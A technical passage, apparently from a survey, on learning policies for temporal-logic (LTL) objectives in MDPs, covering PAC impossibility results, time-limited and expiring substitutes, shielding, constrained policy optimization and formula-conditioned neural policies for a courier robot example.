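With δ = 0.05, this is about 230 samples if p is 0.01, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The environment has three states and two actions whatever p is, so no number of samples calculated from ε, δ and the size of the environment is large enough for every p. Letting the learner try any action in any state without walking there first would not help, since it would still have to wait for a door to open.

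The same two buildings rule out "never enter the cellar", because the robot avoids the cellar exactly when it reaches the mail room. To cover all other non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues look for what they call an uncommittable word. A word is the sequence of labels that a run produces. It is uncommittable if it repeats some pattern forever and yet, however often the pattern has already occurred, one fixed continuation would reverse the verdict. Three examples show the idea:

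- An endless stay in an empty corridor satisfies G not hazard, but a step into the hazard zone at any later time would violate it.
- The same endless stay violates F coffee, but a visit to the coffee machine at any later time would satisfy it.
- An endless stay in the office satisfies G F office, but if the robot ever left for good, the formula would be false.

Such a word lets us relabel the two buildings so that the new formula is true exactly when the robot gets through the mail-room door. For G F office, we label the lobby and the mail room "office" and leave the cellar unlabeled. Longer patterns need a chain of rooms in place of each room. A learner that could handle G F office in every environment could also handle F h in these two, which is impossible.

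It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. The proof uses the formula's Rabin automaton. Suppose the formula is not a guarantee formula, meaning that its satisfaction is not always certain after finitely many steps. Then the automaton must have an accepting cycle from which a path leads to a rejecting cycle. Otherwise, entering an accepting cycle would guarantee satisfaction, and the formula would be a guarantee formula. Following the accepting cycle forever gives the uncommittable word, and the path to the rejecting cycle gives the continuation that violates the formula. The same argument with accepting and rejecting swapped covers every formula that is not a safety formula. Only finitary formulas are both guarantee and safety formulas, so every other formula has an uncommittable word. Alur and colleagues proved a weaker result at about the same time, using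 a single safety formula as the counterexample.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learners. One test used the two-door environment with a tolerance of 0.1, values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and up to 100,000 samples. They repeated each training run many times to estimate how often it produced a nearly optimal policy. This success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, but the rise began later for smaller values of p. The same pattern appeared in a grid world where the robot sometimes failed to leave certain squares. The algorithms do learn, but an engineer who doesn't know p cannot tell how many samples they will need.

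### Changing what counts as success

The simplest way round the theorem is to make the formula finitary by adding a time limit. The learner can then earn a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula within H steps, and existing PAC algorithms apply. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples that Yang and colleagues derive is at most

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε,

where |S| is the number of states in the product MDP and |A| the number of actions. No transition probability appears in it. It is still a very large number. With 100 product states, four actions, a limit of 500 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the second term alone is 2.5 × 10¹⁶. Plain LTL is also a clumsy language for time limits, since "a holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms.

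A designer who knows how long a good policy takes to reach the goal can use that time to calculate a step limit for each run. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) assumes a known bound L on the expected number of steps that some optimal strategy needs to reach the goal. Stopping runs after 2(L + 1)/ε steps then changes the probability of reaching the goal by at most ε/2. For L = 50 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 2,040 steps.

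Littman and colleagues keep the temporal operators but let them expire at random. In their geometric LTL, "eventually" means "before a randomly chosen deadline", and "always" means "until a randomly chosen moment". Suppose each operator expires with probability 0.01 at every step, so that it lasts 100 steps on average. A robot that enters the hazard zone with probability 0.001 per step then satisfies "always not hazard" with probability about 0.91 instead of 0. Small errors in the estimated probabilities now have small effects, which makes learning possible, but the formula no longer requires the robot to avoid the hazard forever.

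Yang, Littman and Carbin later found a general condition that covers both time limits and expiring operators. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* treats an objective as any rule that assigns a score to each infinite run. The objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable if we count only samples and ignore computation. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, then H is computable, and so is the whole learning procedure.

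The proof cuts each run off at step H, continues it in an arbitrary fixed way, and uses the score of the resulting run as the reward at step H. This turns the problem into a finite-horizon one, for which PAC algorithms exist. An LTL formula gives every run a score of 1 or 0, so it can be uniformly continuous only if the first H steps always decide the score, which is the definition of a finitary formula.

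Discounted reward machines, geometric LTL and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues all meet the condition, as long as their parameters stay fixed. The result shows which objectives can be learned, but it does not give a practical method, because its proof treats every possible H-step history as a separate state and H can be huge. With the discount factor of 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues used, two runs can agree for about 230,000 steps and still have scores that differ by more than 0.1.

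The guarantee also applies only to the substitute objective, not to the original formula. In the two-door example, the table gives the score of the best policy, which always pushes the mail-room door. A policy that always pushes the cellar door scores 0 in every case.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually reach the mail room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach it within 500 steps | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.0005 |
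| "Eventually" expires with probability 0.01 per step | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Two discount factors, the larger one 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

When p is one in a million, the best score under each of the three substitutes is below 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, every policy is then nearly optimal, including one that always pushes the cellar door. The substitutes are learnable because any policy falls within the tolerance in the cases where a learner would fail on the original objective.

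The substitutes can also change which policy is best. Suppose a third door opens at once and leads to the mail room or the cellar with equal probability. At p = 0.001, a robot with a limit of 500 steps or an "eventually" that expires should take this door, even though the sticky door is certain to open in the end. A designer who picks a deadline or an expiry rate therefore needs some idea of how fast things happen in the environment, the kind of knowledge that geometric LTL was supposed to make unnecessary.

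### Knowing something about the environment

A designer who wants to keep the original formula can instead give the learner a fact about the environment, most commonly a lower bound p_min on the non-zero transition probabilities. If the robot knows that any door that can open does so with probability at least 0.001 on each push, then after 2,995 failed pushes it can be 95% confident that the door cannot open.

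Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, built an algorithm on this idea for reachability. It counts how often each action has led to each next state and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal. It has two main parts:

- *Estimating the odds.* The algorithm uses a cautiously low estimate of each transition probability. The estimates then add up to less than 1, and the algorithm counts the missing part as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound. In one of their examples, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each, and five trials happen to produce one success and four failures. At an error tolerance of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. The upper bound on success drops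 from 1 to 0.68, which is correct even though the sample was misleading.
- *Recognising a trap.* If the agent seems to be going round in a closed set of states, there may be an exit that it has not yet seen. After n tries of an action, the probability of having missed an exit is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Once this is small enough for every action that stays inside the set, the algorithm treats the set as closed and lowers the upper bound there to 0.

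An earlier method needed more than a billion steps before its first update in the five-trial example. The newer algorithm can also stop at any time and report its current bounds, which are correct with probability 1 − δ but may be as loose as 0 and 1.

Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 11 standard MDPs, most of them models of communication protocols and other distributed systems. The gap between the bounds was below 0.06 in five cases, but in two it was still 1, so the bounds did not narrow down the answer at all. When the algorithm also knew how many next states each action could lead to, the gap was below 0.01 in all 11. This suggests that ruling out transitions the learner had never seen was a bigger obstacle than estimating the probabilities of those it had.

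Ashok and colleagues regard a known p_min as a weak assumption in many settings. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and if a system is written as a program, one can read the smallest probability from the code. The assumption is much stronger for a robot in a real building, because it covers every rare event that could matter, such as a spill or a jammed lift.

In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use a different quantity, called the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, this is the number of steps T after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of the end component in which it settles at least twice. The steps up to T are then enough to determine the run's long-run behaviour. For an MDP, T is the longest such time over all policies that always choose the same action in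 the same state.

Given T, their algorithm works for all LTL formulas. It treats any action tried fewer than k times as if it led straight to success, so the agent goes and tries it. The algorithm computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for T steps, updates the counts and repeats. When the current policy can no longer reach a poorly explored action within T steps, the algorithm stops and returns a policy within 6ε of the optimum. The number of samples is polynomial in T, the size of the product MDP, 1/ε and 1/δ.

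Someone still has to supply T. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound from p_min,

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|),

but it grows exponentially with the number of states. With only ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps. The true value may be far smaller, since the bound assumes that the agent has to make a chain of ten unlikely moves in a row.

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the hard lower bound with a probability distribution over possible environments, which the agent updates as it learns. When planning, the agent considers both the task and the value of learning more about the environment. The ideal policy performs best on average over the designer's initial beliefs, which does not guarantee that it is nearly optimal in the actual environment. Computing this policy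 exactly is usually intractable, so they approximate it with a tree search. In their experiments, this method satisfied the formulas more often and with less experience than learners that build no model.

### Counting the failures along the way

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy at the end of training. A regret bound concerns all the policies that the agent uses on the way. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

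R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

An algorithm is regret-free if R(K)/K, the average shortfall per episode, goes to 0. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gave the first such algorithm for LTL. The algorithm first learns which transitions are possible, which requires knowing p_min. It can then find the accepting end components of the product MDP, and the task becomes reaching one of these while avoiding the components from which success is impossible.

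In each episode, the agent picks the most favourable transition probabilities that fit its experience so far and follows the policy that would be best if they were true. This policy either performs nearly as well as the best possible policy or produces experience showing that the chosen probabilities were too favourable.

An episode of an infinite task could go on forever, so the algorithm uses its current model to set a deadline for each one. Majumdar and colleagues count the full loss of 1 for every episode that misses its deadline, and they prove that such episodes become rare. Total regret over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to √K. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

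The constants in their bound are so large that, for ten states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the first term alone keeps the guaranteed average shortfall above 0.1 for more than 500 million episodes. But the bound is a worst case, and in their grid-world experiments the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' algorithm.

The average can also approach zero even if the failures never stop. Suppose the robot follows a perfect policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it is certain to fail. After a million episodes it has failed 1,000 times, an average of 0.001 per episode, and the average keeps falling.

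### Optimal in the end, at an unknown time

Palasamudram and colleagues rule out this endless series of failures without knowing p_min. Their algorithm, described earlier, halves its guess of p_min, its tolerance and the permitted failure probability at every stage, so all three equal 1/2ᵏ in stage k. Each stage runs a batch of simulations, computes lower and upper bounds in much the same way as Ashok and colleagues, and outputs the policy that looks best.

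If p_min is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 on, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Once the tolerance is also below the gap between the best policies and the next best, the policy from stage k is optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, given enough simulations. Because these failure probabilities have a finite sum, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. If the failure probability were a constant 5% per stage, the sum would be infinite and the proof would not rule out infinitely many failures.

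Every policy learned after some stage is therefore optimal, as in the average-reward method of Le and colleagues. To show how late that stage may come, Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap between policies. For ten states, four actions and transition probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻¹¹⁰, and the tolerance would not get that small until stage 366.

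Learning was much faster in practice. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies reached their final quality at stage 2 in the median case. The implementation departed from the theory in some ways to save time, so these runs do not test the full number of simulations that the proof requires. In the "dining philosophers" benchmark, a classic problem about processes that compete for shared resources, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to approach the true value only around stage 16.

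Tight bounds would not solve the problem either, because they are reliable only if the guess is already below the true p_min. A better algorithm also could not signal when it has reached the turning point. Suppose one could, with high probability and in every environment. In a third building, where both doors are walls, every policy is equally good, so the algorithm must eventually signal that it has finished, say after N pushes. If p is small enough in the first two buildings, N pushes will almost certainly open neither door. The algorithm's experience is then the same as in the third building, so it gives the same signal, and in at least one of the first two buildings its policy has at most an even chance of being nearly optimal.

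## Can an agent keep to its specification while it explores?

Most guarantees for learning concern the policy at the end of training, but a courier robot that learns on a real office floor can do damage long before then. Suppose the cellar in the two-door example is a hazard zone. Whatever rule the robot uses to choose its first door, in at least one of the two buildings it picks the cellar door with probability at least one half. It could refuse to push either door, but then it would never get the mail, and somebody would still have to know beforehand that standing still is safe.

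*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* concludes that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the environment. Methods for safe training therefore differ mainly in what they require beforehand, which may be a list of each action's possible outcomes, a simulator, or a policy that is already safe.

### Shielding as a game

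A shield is a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one before training begins, in five steps:

1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton. For G not hazard, it needs only the states "safe so far" and "failed".
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction. It states what may follow each action, without probabilities, and can leave out everything that has no bearing on safety.
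3. Combine the two automata into a game between the environment and the agent. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the first automaton reaches "failed".
4. Compute the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. To do this, start with all states that have not failed, delete those from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
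5. In each state, permit exactly the actions that keep the game in the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

For the courier, the abstraction tracks the robot's speed, from 0 to 3 squares per step, and its distance from the hazard zone. At each step the robot raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and then moves its new speed in squares. At distance 1, moving one square forward takes it into the zone.

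The first round of deletions removes "speed 2 at distance 1", because even a robot that brakes to speed 1 enters the zone. The next round removes "speed 3 at distance 3", because braking there leads to the state just deleted. The shield therefore makes the robot slow down well before the zone. If the floor may be wet, so that a moving robot can slide one square too far, the shield has to act earlier still:

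| Speed the robot wants to move at | Distance needed, dry floor | Distance needed, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Suppose an engineer builds the shield for a dry floor, and somebody then mops the floor. At distance 4, the shield lets the robot move at speed 2. The robot slides three squares instead of two and arrives at distance 1, still at speed 2. From there, no action can keep it out of the zone.

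The shield also stops intervening after the slide. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game as soon as an observation contradicts the abstraction, and the shield then permits every action. Without this rule, the environment could win by making moves that the abstraction rules out, and the shield might have to forbid every action. The proof of safety therefore covers only environments that fit the abstraction.

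Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate a correct abstraction with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could fill the tank from 94. The engineer needs to know the range of each flow, but not the probabilities within it.

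They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a non-zero risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

### Learning behind a shield

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. In the second arrangement, the designer must decide whether to penalize the agent for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

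The usual convergence proofs still apply if the agent can see the shield's state and the shield picks replacement actions by a fixed rule, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP. However, the shield cannot make the robot fetch anything, and a robot that never moves would satisfy it. "Eventually coffee, then mail" is not a safety formula, so the robot has to learn that part of the task from the reward.

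In the experiments, computing each shield took at most about two seconds. A simulated car learning to drive around a block without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster on grid worlds. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level from the simulator's internal state. The grid-world abstractions were also exact. The experiments therefore show how shields perform when their information is correct, but not how often an engineer would get that information right.

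When the shield has to replace an action, some safe actions are better for the task than others. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or switch to a fixed controller. Their shield instead chooses among the safe actions by simulating a few steps ahead with a model of the environment. On grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

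### Shields that allow some risk

If every step has a tiny chance of ending in the hazard zone, a classic shield cannot permit any action. Probabilistic shields allow a chosen level of risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model from the environment's program and computes the risk of every action in every state. It trained agents in a slippery grid world with lava, using risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

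A risk threshold applied to each action can allow much more risk over a whole run than the same threshold applied to the run. If a shield permits any action with up to a 1% risk of entering a hazard zone, a robot that takes 100 such actions has up to a 63% chance of entering it.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the agent a budget for the whole run. Suppose the courier may violate its formula with probability 0.1, and a shortcut leads into the hazard zone with a probability of at most 0.08. If the robot takes the shortcut and gets through, its remaining budget v must satisfy

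0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × v ≤ 0.1,

so v is about 0.02, and the robot can't take the same risk again.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate figures like the 0.08 from samples. They compute an interval for each transition probability and assume the worst value in it. If the robot slips in none of 100 trials, the simple estimate of the slipping probability is 0, while a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. An action that slips 1% of the time will show no slip in 100 trials more than a third of the time, so the simple estimate can easily be too low.

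If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits provably stays within the risk limit. In tests on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and Pacman, shields built on these intervals met the required level of safety, whereas shields built on simple estimates often missed it when samples were few. With very few samples, the intervals could be so wide that no shield existed. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes per training run, which gives only a rough estimate of a probability.

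Intervals cannot rule out an unseen transition, so the method needs a list of the possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities, the same p_min that makes LTL learnable. It also takes its samples from a simulator, where it can try every action in every state, including those that would be dangerous on a real floor. The guarantee therefore carries over to the real floor only if the simulator has the same transition probabilities.

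*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead updates the estimates, the shield and the policy together while the agent learns. It assumes that the designer knows all the states and possible transitions, so only the transition probabilities have to be learned.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A legged robot with dozens of continuous measurements has far too many states for a table, and an abstraction of it is hard to write. The CPO algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) does not use a shield. It trains a neural network on a CMDP, in which expected cost must stay under a limit d, and tries to keep the expected cost of every policy during training under that limit or only slightly over it.

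CPO changes the policy in small steps. From runs of the current policy, it estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much more return the action brings than the current policy would on average, and it does the same for cost. It then looks for the new policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose action probabilities stay within an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ from the old ones.

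The estimates are slightly wrong because they use the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit others. Achiam and colleagues proved that this error is limited:

expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's average action changes the expected cost. The denominator makes this a weak promise. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a run can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. A stricter version of the update would guarantee that costs stay within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

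The implemented algorithm departs further from the theory. It uses linear approximations of the return and the cost, estimated from a limited number of runs, and shortens any step that fails a check against the estimated constraints. If no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, it ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues add a cost for states from which a learned model predicts the agent will soon reach an unsafe state.

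CPO needs less prior knowledge than a shield but gives a weaker guarantee. It needs a cost signal and, for the bound to apply from the start, an initial policy within the cost limit. Within that limit, the agent learns which states incur a cost by entering them.

In the original experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and roughly kept it there. A primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty during training, often overshot the limit. In one task, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then rose faster than the penalty increased. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. On the same task, a penalty of 1 led to huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

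Later tests were less favourable. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to the 2019 benchmark Safety Gym, contains navigation tasks with hazards for several simulated robots. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, measured how many episodes violated the constraints during the last tenth of training:

| Method | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot | Racing car |
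|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2% | 46.9% | 4.8% | 26.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian (adjusts a penalty) | 46.5% | 48.5% | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.8% | 6.6% | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| Hao and colleagues' method | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

These rates do not show that CPO broke its own rule, because it limits only the average cost over all episodes.

Hao and colleagues' method learns to predict future violations. When an update that raises the return would also raise the predicted risk, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. They proved that the corrected update improves both return and predicted risk if the gradients are exact, which they never are in practice. The low violation rates also come from the end of training, after the agents had learned from earlier violations.

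### The price of a narrow margin

With a finite number of states, it is possible to calculate how much experience a CMDP requires. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that learns over episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. The returned policy must earn within ε of the best return. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of episodes they need is

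- SAH³/ε² if the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by ε;
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all.

The first number is the same as for learning without constraints. In the second, ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. If ζ is small, only a narrow range of policies meets the limit.

The second formula arises because the agent can only estimate costs, so it must aim for a stricter limit, d − Δ. It can meet this limit by mixing the best policy with the safest one, using the safest a fraction Δ/ζ of the time. With rewards of at most 1 per step, this loses at most HΔ/ζ in total reward. Keeping that loss below ε/2 limits Δ to at most ζε/(2H). The cost estimates must then be accurate to within Δ instead of ε. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, this multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly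 (ε/Δ)², which is proportional to H²/ζ².

With 100 states, four actions, 50 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 5 billion episodes if small violations are acceptable. For a courier with a cost limit of 0.3 and a slow route with zero cost, ζ is 0.3, and learning a policy with no violation takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ episodes. If the safest route had an expected cost of 0.29, ζ would be 0.01 and the number would be 900 times larger. Liu and colleagues' numbers match known lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

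"No violation" here refers to the policy that the algorithm returns. To measure violation during training, Liu and colleagues subtract the limit from each episode's expected cost and add up the results, so safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. If the courier follows policies with an expected cost of 0.6 for 500 episodes and policies with an expected cost of 0 for another 500, its total violation for a limit of 0.3 is zero. A stricter measure, which Efroni and co-authors introduced in 2020, counts only the amounts above the limit and gives 150.

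The returned policy picks one of the training policies at random for each run, so high and low costs cancel in its average too. In this example, it would choose with equal probability between a policy with twice the permitted cost and one with no cost.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

To keep every episode within the limit, the agent needs a safe policy to follow while it is still learning. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer has a policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit. For a self-driving car, this could be a cautious rule-based controller with a strict speed limit.

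Before each episode, their algorithm proposes a new policy and calculates the highest expected cost it could have, given everything observed so far. It then runs the known safe policy with just enough probability to compensate. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the safe policy costs 0.1, and the new one could cost up to 0.9. The safe policy must then run with probability

(0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75,

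because 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. In the first episode the agent knows nothing, so with 50 steps the new policy could cost up to 50, and the safe policy runs 99.6% of the time. As the estimates improve, the new policies get more of the episodes.

Li and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no policy used during training violates the limit. The proof treats the random choice between the two policies as part of the policy. In the example, one episode in four uses a policy that may have three times the permitted cost.

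Here too, a narrow margin loosens the bound on lost performance. If the known policy's cost were 0.29 instead of 0.1, the bound's largest term would be 400 times greater. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the agent can repeat that policy, without breaking the limit, until it has measured the cost well enough.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies a related idea to continuous movement. It assumes a rough model of the robot, a known bound on the model's error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. The algorithm draws many possible models at random and accepts a new policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. With enough draws, at least one model is probably close to the robot's actual behavior.

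For a state with four measurements and an error bound of 3 (in the theorem's units), a 95% guarantee requires at least 197 million models. Far fewer were enough in practice, and the method also worked on a real robot, but those runs relied on experience instead of the theorem.

### Violations only at the beginning

Li and colleagues also consider a designer who knows only that some strictly safe policy exists. The agent must first find one, with no guarantee that it will stay within the cost limits during the search. In this phase, one part of the algorithm puts more weight on the limits the agent is doing worst on, and another part learns to lower the weighted cost. The phase ends when the measured costs have stayed so far below the limits that chance is an unlikely explanation. From then on, the agent uses a mixture of the policies it has tried as its safe policy, and with high probability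 it never exceeds a limit again.

The total violation therefore stops growing, however long training continues. Li and colleagues call it constant, but it may be large. For the courier with 100 states, four actions, 50 steps and a margin of 0.3, their bound on the length of the first phase is on the order of 3 trillion episodes. They multiply that length by the highest possible cost of an episode to bound the total violation, so the bound would hold even if every episode in the phase had that cost. The bound also assumes that the robot can start a new episode after each one, which it cannot do if it has fallen down a stairwell.

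## What guarantees survive when the policy is a neural network?

Most of the sample bounds so far grow with the number of states and actions. A robot that steers by laser distances or camera images has far too many possible states to list in a table, so it needs a neural network instead. The proofs then no longer cover the trained policy. Engineers can still measure how often that policy satisfies its formula, and for small systems with known dynamics they can sometimes prove a bound.

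### Where the tabular proofs fail

With a table, each Q-learning update changes only one entry, and the convergence proof relies on this. In a network, all the estimates share the same parameters, so updating one changes others too.

In a textbook example, Q-learning diverges with a network that has a single parameter w. The network estimates the value of one corridor square as w and the next as 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The robot always moves from the first square to the second, so Q-learning pulls the first estimate towards γ × 2w, which is 1.98w when γ = 0.99. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% with each such update and is more than 11,000 times larger after 100 of them. In a table, the first estimate would settle at 0.99 times the second. Updates from the second square would pull the network's w back towards 0, but only if the learner makes enough of them.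 Techniques used in practice usually keep training stable, but they do not restore the convergence proof.

Exact optimisation of the product MDP also fails when the policy is a neural network. The theorems about sinks and paired discount factors show that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Network training, however, improves a policy in small steps and may stop at a local optimum. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods give no formal guarantee for such a policy, except possibly when the state and action spaces are finite. Even a nearly optimal return may not give a nearly optimal satisfaction probability, as Alur and colleagues showed.

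The theorems also need discount factors very close to 1, which work badly with networks. Suppose the courier is 50 steps from the office and γ is 0.99999. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the trip and lowers the value by about 0.002%. A table can eventually capture that difference, but a network whose estimates are off by 1% cannot, so a robot that follows them may wander without ever arriving. With γ = 0.9, the same mistake lowers the value by 19%, but the reward at the office, 50 steps away, is discounted to 0.5% of its size.

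Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, face this choice openly. They first describe "eventual discounting", which discounts visits to accepting states but not the steps between them. For the policy with the highest such return, the loss in satisfaction probability is at most

2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest number of accepting visits, on average, that any policy makes in runs that fail. If O is 10, the bound is 0.20 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999. But this return is the same for a robot that fetches coffee in ten steps and one that takes ten thousand. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step after all, accepting that the best policy may then satisfy the formula slightly less often.

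### What the automaton still does

The automaton reads only labels, so it evaluates a run correctly whether a table, a network or a person chose the actions. The automaton's current state also serves as the network's memory and is passed to it along with the robot's observations.

For a task that must finish within a time limit, we can run the policy many times and count successes. For an infinite task, we can only record safety violations and count visits to accepting states during a test. Labeling errors make either count less reliable.

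### Policies that take the formula as an input

A network trained for one formula has to be retrained from scratch when the formula changes. Several methods instead give the network a description of the formula as input, so that one policy can attempt many tasks, including some that were not in its training data.

LTL2Action (2021) rewrites the formula as the run proceeds. Once the courier has reached the coffee machine, F(coffee and F mail) becomes F mail, while G not hazard stays the same. A graph neural network then encodes the remaining formula.

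DeepLTL searches the automaton for paths to accepting cycles and turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. For the courier, the sequence is to reach coffee while avoiding the hazard, then reach mail while avoiding it, then keep avoiding it. One part of the network encodes each set of labels, and a recurrent part processes the sequence in order. The agent trains on such sequences, without formulas. At test time, a program translates the new formula into an automaton, lists the possible sequences from the current memory state, and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

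This choice matters when there are several ways to succeed. In an example from Jackermeier and Abate, a robot must reach a green or a yellow region and never touch a blue one. If blue lies close to the route to green, the robot should go to yellow. When the task is "blue, then green", a method that plans only one subtask at a time can pick the wrong blue region, just as the courier's option went to the nearer coffee machine and lengthened the errand.

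GenZ-LTL (2025) gives the network only the current subgoal, such as "reach mail, avoid hazard", and moves to the next once the robot achieves it. It treats the avoid part as a hard constraint. A long, unfamiliar formula may still consist of familiar subgoals, so this network should need to generalise less than one that must interpret the whole formula.

All of these methods except LTL2Action need an automaton, which can be very large for a long formula. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains a second network to predict, from the history so far, whether the run will succeed. The policy uses the predictor's internal features in place of the memory state. In their experiments on grid worlds and a simulated four-legged robot, this did better than automaton-based methods. It also worked on a counting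 task that no finite automaton can express.

They prove that some policy based on these features is optimal if the predictor is accurate and different memory states lead to clearly different chances of success. The second condition is hard to meet early in training. If the courier almost never finishes its errand, "start" and "has coffee" both lead to success with probability near 0, so the predictor can be accurate without distinguishing them.

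### Success on unfamiliar formulas

Researchers had mostly tested these methods in separate environments, which made the methods hard to compare. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests five of them on a common benchmark with 19 environment variants. In LetterWorld, an agent moves around a grid with letters in random places. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives or walks among coloured regions. In the third environment, a robot arm with seven joints moves its gripper between coloured regions in space.

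The table gives the success rate on formulas like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. Each figure is an average over five training runs, each tested 100 times.

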